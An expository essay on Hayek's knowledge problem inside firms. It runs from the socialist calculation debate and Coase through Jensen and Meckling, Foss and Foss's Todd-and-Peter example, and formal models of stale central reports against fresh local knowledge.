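# Hayek's knowledge problem inside firms: when local knowledge defeats central coordination

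## Hayek's argument and the puzzle of the large firm

The knowledge problem is an argument in economics about the limits of central planning. Its best-known statement is *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an article by Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist then at the London School of Economics. Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among many people, that no planning office could collect it in time to use it, and that market prices let people adjust to one another without anyone collecting it. Economists have mostly used the argument to compare whole economies, socialist and capitalist.

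Companies are a harder case for Hayek's argument. A company has a head office, budgets and plans, and its managers direct people and machines by instruction. If central direction wastes knowledge that is spread among many people, large companies should do badly, yet some employ more people than live in Iceland.

### What Hayek was answering

*The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) traces the century-long dispute over economic calculation under socialism to the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises in 1920. Mises argued that a state that abolished the market for machines, land and materials would have no prices for them, so it could not tell a cheap method of production from a wasteful one.

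One reply was that a planner might be able to calculate the right prices, because economists had already shown that these would satisfy the same equations as prices in a competitive economy. Vilfredo Pareto, who had helped to develop the equations, counted 70,699 of them for an economy of 100 people and 700 goods, and concluded that the only practical way to solve them was to observe the market's solution. In a 1935 essay, later collected in *Individualism and Economic Order*, Hayek argued that the task was even larger, because a planner who wanted to match a competitive economy could not enter "lathes" as one item. A worn lathe in one town is not a substitute for a new one in another. He guessed that there would be hundreds of thousands of unknowns, and that solving for them with the means of 1935 would take more than a lifetime.

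The Polish economist Oskar Lange then proposed finding prices by trial and error instead of solving the equations, in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936). A Central Planning Board would publish a list of prices for all means of production except labour. Managers of state enterprises would treat those prices as fixed and decide for themselves how much to produce and by what method. At the end of each accounting period, the Board would raise the price of any good that had run short and lower the price of any good whose stocks had piled up.

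Abba Lerner accepted much of this but corrected the managers' instructions. Lange had told them to produce at the lowest average cost and wanted output set so that price equalled that cost. Lerner (1936), in *A Note on Socialist Economics*, objected that this copied a state of perfect competition which no real economy reaches. Using resources well depends on marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. Suppose a country has built too many steel mills. A price that just covers the cost of an extra tonne may then be below the average cost, which includes the cost of the mills. Under Lange's rule, the managers would cut output and leave good mills idle. Lerner's rules were that every producer should make its output at the least total cost, and should make any further output that sells for at least its marginal cost.

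These schemes already leave many decisions to the people on the ground. The Board sets prices but lets each factory choose its own lathes. Hayek could not answer them by pointing to the size of the calculation, which is why the later form of his argument is the one that matters for firms. A head office that charges its divisions a posted price for a shared resource, and raises the price when the resource runs short, is running Lange's scheme on a small scale.

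Hayek replied directly in 1940 that under real competition, a price moves as soon as the people concerned know that conditions have changed. The Board could move it only after those people had reported the change, officials had checked the reports and resolved any contradictions, and every manager had received the new price list. The Board could set a price for a class of goods, but hardly for a particular batch in one warehouse on a given day, so a manager would have no reason to pay extra to relieve a sudden local shortage. And for goods that firms make only to order, such as ships, buildings and much machinery, the Board would have no standing price to adjust.

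The 1945 article is more general. Hayek mentions Lange and Lerner only briefly, as evidence that the dispute was no longer just political, and takes his example of the underlying mistake from Joseph Schumpeter, who did not advocate planning boards. The mistake is to start by assuming that the facts are "given" to a single mind. Hayek grants that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic if someone had all the facts, but nobody does.

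### Five claims

People usually quote this as one argument. It contains several, and a change that defeats one of them can leave another untouched.

Hayek argues that many people hold pieces of the relevant knowledge, that nobody holds all of it, and that the pieces often contradict each other. This alone is not much of an obstacle to a planner, since census offices collect dispersed facts all the time. The case against the planner depends on reasons why collecting this knowledge should fail.

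One reason is that so much of the knowledge is local. Hayek concedes that a body of well-chosen experts may be the best keeper of scientific knowledge. He contrasts this with "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowing that a certain machine is standing half idle, that a colleague has an unused skill, or that there is surplus stock to draw on when a delivery fails. The shipper who fills the empty holds of tramp steamers lives by such knowledge, as does the estate agent who knows which houses are for sale this week. Henderson (2024) observes in *Teaching Notes on Hayek, "The Use of Knowledge in Society"* that economists who draw on the article now often speak simply of "local knowledge". Such facts are hard to convey to a central office because the office needs statistics, which statisticians make by lumping together things that differ in place and quality.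 The decision may depend on exactly those differences. Hayek's concession about experts implies that, even on his view, decisions that rest mainly on general knowledge belong at the centre.

Another part of what people know is tacit, meaning that they can use it but cannot put it fully into words. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Hayek had come close to the idea in 1935, when he wrote that much of the knowledge in use consists in a "technique of thought" that lets an engineer find new solutions quickly as new circumstances arise. The engineer could not send this knowledge to a central planner as a list, because no such list exists. Tacit knowledge differs from local knowledge. An idle machine is a local fact that anyone can report, while a good engineer's sense of which repair will hold may be just as useful in the next town and yet be impossible to write down.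 Better reporting helps with facts like the idle machine but does little to pass on the engineer's judgment. Michael Jensen and William Meckling later used the term "specific knowledge" for any knowledge that is costly to pass on, whether because it is local or because it is tacit.

Hayek also says that economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change". If a plan could stand for years, a planner would have time to gather even the facts that are hard to collect. He thought most economists underrated change because they looked at steady totals and missed the daily adjustments that keep them steady, such as one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver. As evidence, he cites the common experience of businessmen that costs creep up unless a manager constantly works to hold them down, and that two managers with the same equipment can end up with very different costs.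 He gives no figures. In 1940 he allowed that Lange's trial and error would not be so unreasonable if the data were nearly constant. How much central direction loses therefore depends on how fast circumstances change relative to how fast reports travel, which can be calculated.

The last claim, about honesty, does not appear in the 1945 article. In 1940 Hayek remarked that a planning authority could allocate capital sensibly if it could trust what each manager said about how much the enterprise could use. It cannot, because managers who want more capital have reason to promise more than they will deliver. Economists now call this kind of loss an agency problem, meaning that the person who makes a decision, or supplies the facts for it, has aims that differ from the organization's. The rest of the argument does not depend on this problem, since even perfectly loyal managers would send late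 reports and leave out what they could not express. Hayek at one point grants the planners loyal and capable managers to show that their difficulties would remain. He also saw that the usual remedy, auditing managers after the event, backfires because it makes them care more about being able to justify a decision on paper than about getting it right.

### Tin

Hayek saw that this argument against collecting knowledge centrally leaves the opposite problem unsolved. The "man on the spot" knows the local facts but not what is happening elsewhere, and he needs some information about it to fit his decisions to everyone else's.

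Hayek answers with the example of tin. Suppose that somewhere in the world a mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin. The few people who know at first can't get as much tin as they want at the old price, so they offer more and the price rises. A manufacturer on another continent, who has heard nothing about the cause, sees that tin costs more and uses less of it or switches to a substitute. The extra demand raises the substitute's price, so its other users begin to economize on it. The effect spreads to substitutes for the substitute and to things made out of tin. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, most of them without ever learning why.

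Hayek thought it very significant that the cause of tin's scarcity makes no difference. A closed mine and a new use for tin call for the same response from everyone else, so nobody needs to pass the cause along. The manufacturer needs to know how important tin is relative to the other things it could use, and the price conveys that in a single number. The price also gives people a reason to respond, because whoever ignores it pays for doing so. Hayek credits Lerner, with some irony, with rediscovering this point in Adam Smith.

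Hayek does not claim that the result is perfect. He says only that people "move in the right direction", and prices do the job less well when they are rigid. Tin is also an easy example for his argument because it is much the same everywhere and has a world price. Neither is true of the ships and special machines he had cited against Lange. Most of what one department of a company supplies to another resembles the ships more than the tin, such as half-finished designs or a week of a particular engineer's attention. Markets handle such things through tenders and contracts, but more slowly and at greater cost.

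The tin story also shows why local decisions need coordinating, since tin that one factory uses is not available to another. Interdependence is the degree to which the best choice in one unit depends on what other units choose. A manager who knows only the local facts can decide well when there is no interdependence, but when there is a lot, can make a decision that is sensible locally and harms everyone else.

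### Why there are firms at all

In *The Nature of the Firm*, published eight years before Hayek's article, the British economist Ronald Coase (1937) pointed to a gap in the standard account of prices. Textbooks described workers and materials moving to wherever they earned most, but Coase noted that inside a company, a workman who moves from department Y to department X does so "because he is ordered to do so". Coase took this use of orders in place of prices to be the distinguishing mark of a firm, and asked why it existed in an economy where prices were supposed to coordinate everything.

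He explained that using prices has costs, because buyers have to find out the relevant prices and then negotiate a contract for each exchange. When a buyer needs a service over a long period and cannot yet say exactly what it will be, a detailed contract is hard to write. An employment contract avoids this problem because the worker agrees, for a wage, to follow the employer's directions within certain limits, and the employer fills in the details later. This gives the employer authority, the right to direct another person's work.

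Directing work inside a firm also has costs. As a firm takes on more activities, the person in charge finds each additional one harder to organize and makes more mistakes about where people and equipment are worth most. So the firm grows until organizing one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying on the market or leaving the work to another firm. Coase expected the internal costs to rise faster when the work is spread over many places, when its parts are unlike one another, and when relevant prices are likely to change. Hayek's argument gives reason to expect the same. Coase noted that technology such as the telephone makes a scattered business easier to run, which should make firms larger, but also makes markets easier to use. If it helps markets more, firms will shrink.

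Foss and Foss (2008), in *Hayekian Knowledge Problems in Organizational Theory*, state the puzzle that arises when Hayek is read alongside Coase: if decentralization always makes better use of dispersed knowledge, there is hardly room for any firms except very small ones. Managers at a corporation's head office know no more about which machine is idle today than officials in a ministry would. Coase explains what a firm gains by avoiding the market, but not how a manager who lacks the facts can direct people well enough to keep that gain.

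In 1945 Hayek used "planning" to mean the direction of a whole economy under one plan, so he was not aiming at firms. He described competition as planning too, by many separate persons. He added that even a large mechanized plant keeps going because it can turn to the market for roof tiles, stationery and a thousand other things nobody had planned for. Evan Durbin, a socialist economist, had argued that businessmen solve the planner's problems every day. In a footnote, Coase agreed that there was something in this, but replied that a state imposes its plan on industry, while firms arise voluntarily and survive only where they are the more efficient method. In a competitive system, he wrote, there is an "optimum" amount of planning. This makes it less surprising that firms exist, but it doesn't explain what goes on inside a successful firm that a planning board could not have copied.

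### Hayek's later answer

Hayek returned to this problem in 1973 in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, which distinguishes designed orders, such as a firm or an army, from orders that form without a designer, such as a market or a language. He says designed orders face this problem too, because the organizer must want people to use knowledge "that he himself does not possess". Only in the simplest organization could one mind settle every detail.

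An organization can make use of local knowledge by relying less on commands. The organizer uses commands to assign each person a function, set the purpose and fix some general features of the method. Rules cover what the commands leave open, and within the rules people decide the details using what they know. The more complex the organization, the more it has to depend on rules rather than specific orders. Hayek had illustrated the difference in 1940, when he compared Lange's price-fixing to an attacking army in which every man moves only by special command and by the exact distance ordered. In the better army he described, each unit takes whatever opportunity it finds, though the army presumably still has a headquarters.

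In current economic terms, Hayek is describing how a firm distributes decision rights, which are recognized powers to decide particular matters within the firm. Centralization places these rights with headquarters or senior managers. Delegation gives a right to someone lower down, usually within limits, and the senior manager can take it back. This distinguishes delegation from a market, where the owner of a tin smelter has no superior who can take away the right to decide how to run it.

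Foss and Foss find the answer unsatisfactory. If designed rules let a firm use knowledge that its head office lacks, why couldn't a planning board get the same benefit by designing rules for a whole economy? Hayek never compares the two cases in a way that settles this. Foss and Foss also read him as believing that managerial authority is inefficient even inside firms. That goes a little far, because in his 1973 account commands still assign the functions and set the aims.

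The book offers material for a reply. On Hayek's account, an organization's rules make sense only once someone has given each member a place and a purpose. People who join a firm accept this for the sake of some limited end. The members of a society share no such end, and their rules have to work for purposes that the people who made them never knew about. Coase's point about voluntary firms also helps, because a company that organizes something badly can see what outsiders charge for it and go back to buying it, whereas a board that runs the entire economy has no outside suppliers to compare itself with.

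Together these reasons explain fairly well why a firm is not a small Soviet Union, but they apply less to very large firms. A corporation with hundreds of thousands of employees in dozens of trades has little common purpose, and much of what it does internally has no outside price. Hayek also does not say which matters the organizer should settle by command and which to leave open, except that more should be left open as complexity increases. The economist Israel Kirzner, whom Foss and Foss quote, expected firms to grow until the advantages of central planning just balance the added difficulties of knowledge. That is probably right, but it does not measure either the advantages or the difficulties.

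### A company with two teams

For example, a software company might have two product teams, Team A and Team B, that share a pool of 100 servers. Each team knows its own needs, which change daily. Headquarters sees both teams' needs, but only through reports that arrive every Friday, and it divides up the servers on Monday for the week ahead.

One Monday, headquarters gives each team 50 servers. On Wednesday, Team A discovers that a new feature needs 20 more servers than expected. That afternoon, a customer of Team B cancels a trial, leaving 20 of Team B's servers idle. Headquarters learns of both events on Friday and corrects the division the following Monday. By then, Team A may have rewritten the feature and Team B may have found another customer. An engineer in Team A suspected on Tuesday that the feature would cause trouble, but the report has no line for that. And if the teams notice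 that headquarters gives more to whoever asks for more, they will start to exaggerate their needs in the Friday reports.

But headquarters has knowledge of its own. It may be about to close down Team B's product or negotiating for another 50 servers, and only headquarters sees both teams' needs, even if it learns of them late.

The company could keep the decision at headquarters and ask for daily reports. It could give each team a permanent 50 servers, which avoids the reports but leaves 20 servers idle on Wednesday while Team A waits. It could charge the teams for servers out of their budgets, and raise the charge when the pool runs short. Or it could adopt the sort of rule Hayek had in mind, under which either team may borrow servers the other is not using and must return them on request. That rule would have solved Wednesday's shortage without headquarters knowing about it. It would not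 help in a week when both teams are short, because someone would then have to judge which need matters more, and neither team knows much about the other's.

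## Arguments over whether the claim transfers to firms

The software company with two teams could send better reports to headquarters, or it could let the teams settle the server question between themselves. The economists Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, treated these as two ways of solving one problem. A decision tends to go well when the person with the right to make it also has the knowledge it needs. When the right and the knowledge are held by different people, a firm can move either one, and the choice depends on what each move costs. Jensen and Meckling complained that Hayek never mentioned the cost of moving knowledge, although his argument rests on it.

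Knowledge ranges from general, which is easy to transfer, to specific, which is hard to transfer. It has been transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it. Buying a physics book doesn't transfer knowledge of physics, which is why students pay thousands of dollars for help learning it. By this measure, scientific knowledge is specific, although Hayek was willing to leave it to central experts. Specific knowledge also exists at every level of a company. A machine operator knows the quirks of one machine, but the chief financial officer probably knows most about how the company should raise money, so the argument does not always favour leaving decisions to the people at the bottom.

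Even a simple fact can be expensive to pass on, because nobody knows beforehand which facts headquarters will need. After a bad decision, it is often easy to name the one fact that would have prevented it. Team B's cancelled trial would have taken one line to report, but so would a hundred other events that week that turned out not to matter. Jensen and Meckling therefore count the cost of sending all the facts, most of which headquarters would never use.

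### What markets do that firms cannot

Hayek assumed that in a market the right to decide ends up with people who have the relevant knowledge. Jensen and Meckling argue that this happens because owners can sell their rights and keep the proceeds. Someone who knows how to fill a half-empty freighter will pay more for the use of its hold than someone who does not, so that person acquires the right without anyone directing the transfer. Owners also have a reason to use an asset well, because they bear the loss if its sale price falls and keep the gain if it rises.

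A firm may give a machine operator the right to run and maintain a machine, but not to sell it and keep the money. If the firm gave all its employees rights they could sell, it would turn each of them into a separate business and leave nothing for the shareholders. Senior managers therefore have to do deliberately what sales do automatically in a market. They assign decision rights through job descriptions, budgets and committee seats. Employees have their own aims, so managers must also measure how well they use those rights and reward or punish them accordingly.

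The strongest case for applying Hayek's argument to firms is that a firm has the same scattered knowledge as a market but has given up the market's main way of dealing with it. Jensen and Meckling concede that their reasoning, taken to its extreme, leaves "no room for the firm". Since firms exist, they must gain something large enough to make up for the loss, such as economies of scale, a better spread of risk, or the chance to combine the knowledge of engineers, marketers and factory managers when a new product needs all three.

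The substitutes for saleable rights go wrong in predictable ways. If a company tells a factory to produce a set quantity at the lowest cost, and headquarters can't easily see the quality, the factory's manager can save money by lowering it. If headquarters judges the manager by average cost, the manager will aim for the output that minimizes it, whether or not the company can use that much, which is close to the mistake Lerner found in Lange's rules. Judging a division by its profit works better when it sells to outsiders, because headquarters can then rely on customers who can buy elsewhere to judge the quality.

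Jensen and Meckling also discuss strategic planning at General Electric in its heyday, when the company judged managers by how closely their results matched a plan. They call this the private version of central planning, since it works only if the central staff know enough to set the right targets. They see the failure of large planning staffs in many American corporations as support for their theory, but they cite only a few articles from the business press and the *Harvard Business Review*, so the example illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

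They describe the firm's choice as a trade-off. As a decision right moves down the hierarchy from the chief executive's office, the cost of poor information falls until the right reaches the people with the relevant specific knowledge. The cost of conflicting aims starts at zero and rises by more with each level. The best place for the right is the level where moving it one step further down would save exactly as much on information as it would add through conflicting aims.

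The best place for a decision right is always somewhat above the best-informed person. As the right moves down the hierarchy, the cost of poor information stops falling when it reaches that person, but the agency problem is still getting worse. Moving the right slightly back up therefore sacrifices almost no knowledge and gains some control, so even a well-run firm will leave some decisions with people who know less than their subordinates. Jensen and Meckling do not measure either cost. They also set the agency problem at zero at the top, which assumes that the chief executive wants what is best for the firm, although they had become famous for questioning that assumption.

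New technology can shift the best place to make decisions toward headquarters or toward local managers. Mrs. Fields' Cookies used it to monitor its shops closely from headquarters and send them daily and even hourly directions. J.C. Penney, a department store chain, used closed-circuit television to shift decisions to local managers. Its central buyers in New York displayed the goods on screen, and the local managers, who knew their customers' tastes, chose what to stock.

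### Authority over people who know more

In Jensen and Meckling's account, a chief executive still assigns decision rights. Other writers doubt that authority can work at all over employees who know more than their bosses. Minkler (1993), in *Knowledge and internal organization*, argued that "it is pointless for the entrepreneur to monitor the worker" in such a case. Foss (2001), in *Misesian Ownership and Coasian Authority in Hayekian Settings*, quotes the remark and explains how this differs from the usual agency problem. Economists usually assume that an employer cannot see how hard an employee worked or what difficulties came up, but does know what the employee could have done. Minkler's employer does not know all the options, so counting hours might help him check for laziness but would not show him that employees are failing to use a better method he has never heard of.

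Foss and Foss quote the organization theorist Anna Grandori's stronger claim that dispersed knowledge causes authority "to fail in all its forms", along with an earlier list of what authority requires. One person must be able to take in and handle all the relevant information and skill. Employees must be willing to accept orders, superiors must be able to observe what they do, and the organization must be small enough not to overload its communication channels. Hardly any large company meets all these conditions. But this is not a case for replacing firms with markets. In *Neither Hierarchy nor Identity* (2001), Grandori saw little evidence or theoretical reason to credit either firms or markets as such with a special ability to handle knowledge, and thought it better to ask whether each particular mechanism can handle a given kind of knowledge at all, and at what cost.

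A different reason for doubt is that nobody can say in advance which knowledge a firm will need. In *The Firm as a Distributed Knowledge System*, Tsoukas (1996) replaces "society" with "the firm" in Hayek's description of society's economic problem. He grants that people deliberately design firms, unlike societies, but thinks firms still lack any "overseeing mind".

Tsoukas's main example is a stock controller, whose formal job is to reorder materials when they fall to a set level. In practice the controller must also stay on good terms with suppliers, notice small changes in what users need, and try new sources without offending the old ones. An observer could write rules that fit everything the controller has done, but no set of rules can fully explain how to apply those rules. Tsoukas uses an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which someone told to keep adding 2 reaches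 1,000, starts adding 4, and insists that this is how they understood the instruction. Most people continue correctly because they share a training that none of them could put into words, and adding more rules would raise the same difficulty.

Photocopier technicians have a repair manual, but they also need to find out how the customer has been using the machine, keep the customer's trust and protect their own standing among other technicians. Any of these may decide how a visit goes, and nobody can tell beforehand which one will. A firm can shape what it expects of its technicians, but it has much less influence over the habits they bring or the situations they walk into. Sometimes the firm benefits from these outside influences. Arthur Fry, a chemist at 3M, got the idea that led to Post-it notes while singing in a church choir, a source of knowledge that the company's planners would not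 have anticipated.

Hayek's answer is that organizations must rely on rules as well as commands, but if Tsoukas is right, those rules work only for people who share the background needed to apply them. Foss, McCaffrey and Dorobat (2021), in *When Henry Met Fritz*, are more hopeful and argue that a firm's rules can capture tacit and dispersed knowledge gained through experience. That seems plausible for rules that have grown out of the work over many years, but less so for rules that headquarters wrote recently.

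Tsoukas's argument does not go as far as the phrase about an overseeing mind suggests. 3M was well known for encouraging employees to pursue unofficial projects, and someone with authority had to adopt and protect that policy. Its managers could make Post-it notes more likely without foreseeing them. Jensen and Meckling also noticed that nobody knows beforehand which fact will matter, but they treated this as a cost that a firm can weigh against other costs. Tsoukas treats it as a limit in principle, which is harder to use when a company has to choose who will make a decision.

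### Two kinds of authority

Foss and Foss think these writers move too quickly from dispersed knowledge to the failure of authority. As they reconstruct the argument, authority requires a boss to know a good deal about what employees know and can do. When knowledge is dispersed, the boss doesn't know this, so authority is inefficient and some other mechanism has to take over. They accept that bosses are often ignorant in this way, but deny that authority always requires this knowledge.

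They rely on two accounts of authority by the American social scientist Herbert Simon, forty years apart. In his 1951 model of employment, a worker agrees to let a boss choose among a set of actions, and the larger the set, the greater the boss's authority. When they agree on the wage, both know the possible actions and roughly what each would cost and yield, but neither knows which will turn out best. Later the boss learns the circumstances and orders an action, and the worker obeys without judging its merits, as long as it is within the agreed set. The boss therefore has to know what the worker can do.

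By 1991 Simon was writing that authority is "not used exclusively, or even mainly, to command specific actions". More often the boss names a result to achieve, a principle to apply or a limit to respect, and leaves the method to the employee. The boss then needs to know which results are worth having and which limits matter, but not what the employee's options are. Foss and Foss therefore define authority to include the power to delegate a right, restrict it, veto its use or take it back.

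They argue that someone needs these powers because employees' decisions affect other parts of the firm. For example, two laboratories may pay for the same research, or two divisions may launch products that take each other's customers.

### Todd and Peter

Foss and Foss then use an example to show that the effect of dispersed knowledge depends on who is ignorant of what. Todd employs Peter, who can take either of two actions, y and z. Three situations may arise, p, b and q, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The table gives the benefit to Todd and the cost to Peter of each action in each situation. The figures are already weighted by probability, so they can be added up.

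| | Situation p | Situation b | Situation q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action y | benefit 6, cost 6 | benefit 60, cost 12 | benefit 32, cost 10 |
| Action z | benefit 20, cost 10 | benefit 48, cost 7 | benefit 20, cost 2.2 |

Suppose both men know everything in the table and Todd can see which situation has arisen. Todd will order z in p, and y in b and q. (The article's text has him ordering z in q, but its totals require y.) The expected benefit is 20 + 60 + 32 = 112. The expected cost is 10 + 12 + 10 = 32, which is also the lowest flat wage Peter would accept. So the surplus is 80.

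Todd could instead hire Peter as an outside contractor and fix the action in advance. The surplus would be 68.8 if the contract specified z, or 70 if it specified y. Employment does better because Todd can see the situation before choosing the action. A contract that listed the right action for every situation could match employment, provided the two could foresee all the situations and prove afterwards which one had occurred.

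Some kinds of ignorance are no more an argument against employment than against an outside contract, because Peter and Todd could mislead each other in the same ways under either. If only Peter knows his costs, he can exaggerate them. By claiming that y costs him 20 in situation b instead of 12, he would make z look slightly better to Todd, who might then leave y out of the agreement. If only Todd knows the probabilities, he can understate the chance of situations in which he will order costly work, and so get Peter to accept too low a wage.

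Next, suppose Todd doesn't know that y is a solution in situation b. He orders z there, and the surplus drops from 80 to 73. Peter has no reason to correct him, because y would cost him 5 more for the same wage. The only option Peter would gladly suggest is y in situation p, where it would save him 4 and cost Todd 14. Giving orders still produces 4.2 more than the outside contract for z that Foss and Foss use as the comparison, so employment is worth choosing if supervising an employee costs less than that. A boss with some gaps in his knowledge can therefore still do better by giving orders than by fixing everything in advance, which counts against the claim that authority fails in all its forms.

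Orders stop working when only Peter knows the actions and what they cost and yield, even if Todd can still see the situation. Foss and Foss concede that Peter must then have discretion. They do not work out how he would use it, but by their own figures, discretion alone would turn out badly. On a flat wage, a Peter who cares only about saving effort would choose y in p and z in b and q. The surplus would be 58.8, less than under a fixed contract for z, which Todd would not know enough to write.

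| Arrangement | Actions in p, b, q | Benefit | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd gives orders and knows all the options | z, y, y | 112 | 32 | 80 |
| Todd gives orders, unaware that y works in b | z, z, y | 100 | 27 | 73 |
| Outside contract for y | y, y, y | 98 | 28 | 70 |
| Outside contract for z | z, z, z | 88 | 19.2 | 68.8 |
| Peter decides on a flat wage and saves effort | y, z, z | 74 | 15.2 | 58.8 |

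Paying Peter a share of the results would help, but the share would have to be large. In situation q, choosing y instead of z adds 12 to the benefit and 7.8 to Peter's cost, so he will choose y only if he keeps more than 65 per cent of what he adds. Todd could instead sell Peter the whole job for a fixed fee. Peter would then keep the entire benefit and make the best choice every time, as long as Todd told him which situation had arisen. Jensen and Meckling found this kind of saleable right in markets, but once Peter has bought the job, he is no longer an employee. To keep him as an employee, Todd must be able to measure the benefit well enough to pay for it, or find some other reason to trust him.

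### Judging people instead of actions

Foss and Foss call it an epistemic fallacy to suppose that an employer must know an employee's options to make sensible decisions about that employee. They point out that most people don't know what a plumber could do about a leak, yet they can hire one based on reputation. The comparison shows that people can deal with one another despite such ignorance, but not that a boss adds anything, since the plumber is usually an independent tradesman and the customer can get another quote.

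The American economist Frank Knight gave defenders of hierarchy a better argument in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), where he wrote that business judgment is "chiefly judgment of men". For Knight, controlling a business mostly means choosing other people to control it. A manager knows about engineering by knowing which engineers to believe, and the manager's superior has to judge how well the manager does that. A hierarchy built on such judgments can even use tacit knowledge, because the engineers who have it never need to put it into words for their superiors.

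In another example, a boss contributes something besides choosing people. Jane can tell which situation has arisen but not what it calls for, while Peter and his colleague Will know how to do their own tasks. Todd knows that in situation b Peter should do y and Will should do d, and that in situation q Will must never do d. None of them could manage the work alone. Todd knows how the jobs depend on each other but not how to do them, much as the software company's headquarters can see that the two teams compete for the same servers without understanding either team's code.

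This is the most persuasive part of the reply, because it identifies something that a manager can know better than the specialists. But it relies heavily on Todd's knowledge of how the jobs fit together, which could be wrong or out of date. It also makes it harder to accept Hayek's argument against planning boards while rejecting it for firms, since a board could know which industries depend on each other, just as Todd knows which jobs do. In *Hayekian Knowledge Arguments*, a blog post about the article, Foss (2008) calls the point's implications for the theory of socialism an open question.

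In the 2001 article, Foss gives further reasons for keeping a boss. Sometimes the boss has the deciding piece of information. If headquarters has secretly decided to drop Team B's product, Team B's detailed knowledge of its need for servers matters little, and headquarters may not be able to explain why. In other cases, several units have to act together quickly, and a mediocre decision now is better than a good one next month. It may also be cheaper for one central person than for many to negotiate with suppliers and keep employees' incentives consistent.

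### Work that the manager cannot follow

Knight's answer works only if managers can tell good judgment from bad. Foss suggests that an employer can predict the financial results and check them against the accounts, an idea he traces to both Knight and Mises. This is reasonable for a division with its own products and outside customers, but much less useful for judging one engineer in a team of forty, whose decisions may not affect sales for two years and whose contribution nobody can separate from the others'. The factory manager who quietly lowers quality also looks good in the accounts for a while.

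A manager who cannot follow the work could ask another expert to assess it, but must then choose that expert. A poor choice near the top may harm every level below, because a head engineer with bad judgment will hire and promote other engineers. Foss and Foss speculate that the judgment of the person with the final say may be the ultimate limit on a firm. They admit that researchers know little about how ignorance affects managers' decisions or how much it harms the organization.

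Foss and Foss also challenge their opponents to explain why knowledge problems should grow with a firm's size, as Coase and Kirzner expected. If managers can cope by delegating, it is not obvious why larger firms should have more difficulty. The usual explanation is that larger firms take on more dissimilar activities, but Foss and Foss object that nobody has a clear way to measure dissimilarity. A natural answer is that each new kind of work gives senior managers one more kind of expert to judge, though this is also difficult to measure.

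Part of the dispute is over what "authority" means. Grandori, as quoted by Foss and Foss, describes it as "a centralized decision-making system", which fits the boss Simon described in 1951 much better than the one he described in 1991. Foss and Foss defend a boss who picks people, sets goals and limits, and leaves the rest alone, and Jensen and Meckling's chief executive does much the same. All of them could agree that headquarters should not order particular actions when only the employees know the options.

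They would find it harder to agree on when a boss of the 1991 kind does better than an outside contract, which depends largely on whether the boss can recognize a good result. Minkler's remark about pointless monitoring is too strong for a salesperson whose methods are a mystery but whose orders arrive every week. It is closer to the truth for a computer security specialist, who succeeds when nothing goes wrong. The manager can't follow the specialist's methods, and a quiet year may mean that the specialist is excellent or that nobody tried to break in.

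## Formal models of local knowledge and central coordination

Jensen and Meckling weighed the cost of poor information against the cost of conflicting aims but gave no way to calculate either. Mathematical models of organizations do, though each covers only one or two obstacles to central coordination. In some models, everyone is honest but reports arrive late. In others, headquarters lacks the time to look into every problem. In still others, reports arrive immediately but come from people with a stake in the decision.

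### Old reports

The oldest of these models belong to team theory, which the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). A team here is a group whose members all want the same result but know different things and control different decisions. Because the members share a goal, there is no agency problem, and the remaining question is who should know what, and how soon.

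Moeller and Krishnamachari (2026), in *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions*, use this approach to ask when current local information is more useful than complete but older information. Their intended applications are wireless networks and groups of servers, but the calculation also works for a company. Suppose the software company rents its servers by the day, and somebody must estimate each morning how many the two teams will need in total. The teams' needs are independent, each with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. Team A's leader knows exactly what Team A needs this morning, but only the average for Team B. Headquarters knows what both teams needed last Friday.

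Team A's leader will typically misjudge Team B's need by 20 servers, because that is how far it tends to be from its average. The error at headquarters depends on how long conditions last. If a team needed 20 more servers than usual on Friday, the best guess is that it will still need some of those extra servers on a later day. Moeller and Krishnamachari assume that this expected extra need shrinks at a steady rate, to e^(−t/T) of its original size after t days. T is the coherence time, which is how long the expected extra need takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its original size.

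Squared errors make the comparison easy. Let V be the variance of one team's need. The leader's expected squared error is V. The total need has a variance of 2V, and a report t days old accounts for a share e^(−2t/T) of it, which leaves headquarters with an expected squared error of 2V(1 − e^(−2t/T)). The leader does better when

V < 2V(1 − e^(−2t/T)), or t > ½ ln 2 × T ≈ 0.35T.

One current reading is more accurate than a complete report once the report is older than about a third of the coherence time, T. If T is ten days, this happens after three and a half days. On Monday, when Friday's report is three days old, headquarters would typically be off by 19 servers and Team A's leader by 20. The error at headquarters grows to between 22 and 23 by Wednesday and to almost 25 by the next Friday. If T were three weeks, headquarters would remain more accurate than the leader all week, but if T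 were one week, it would already be less accurate on Monday.

### Sharing a resource

Guessing a total is simpler than deciding how much each team should use. Moeller and Krishnamachari also model n units that draw on a common resource. Each unit gains from using more when its local conditions are good, and a number q measures how quickly the gain from extra use tails off. Another number, the coupling γ, measures how much the cost to everyone rises with total use, as it would if the company had to pay more for each additional server. Fresh local knowledge wins when the age of the overview, divided by the coherence time, exceeds

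½ ln [ (q + γ)(q + γ(n − 1)) / (q(q + γn)) ].

With q set to 1, the thresholds are as follows.

| Coupling | Two units | Ten units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 1.15 |

When the units do not affect each other, any delay in reporting makes local decisions better. As interdependence grows, a central overview stays useful for longer. For ten units with a coupling of 1, local knowledge alone removes 55 per cent of the loss from acting on no information, but with a coupling of 10 it removes only 10 per cent. For the company's two teams and a coherence time of ten days, the corresponding thresholds are 1.4 days and 8.8 days. Since the reports are between three and seven days old during the working week, the teams should decide in the first case and headquarters in the second. The model does not cover a strict limit such as the pool of 100 servers, but a very high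 coupling approximates one, and the threshold rises without bound as coupling increases. Under such a limit, a team that can't tell what the other needs has no good reason to take more than its 50 servers.

When teams decide locally in this model, each takes into account how its response would harm the others. With a coupling of 1, each team therefore responds to its own news half as strongly as it would alone. This is close to the sort of rule Hayek thought organizations should rely on, but the teams follow it only because they have a common aim in the model.

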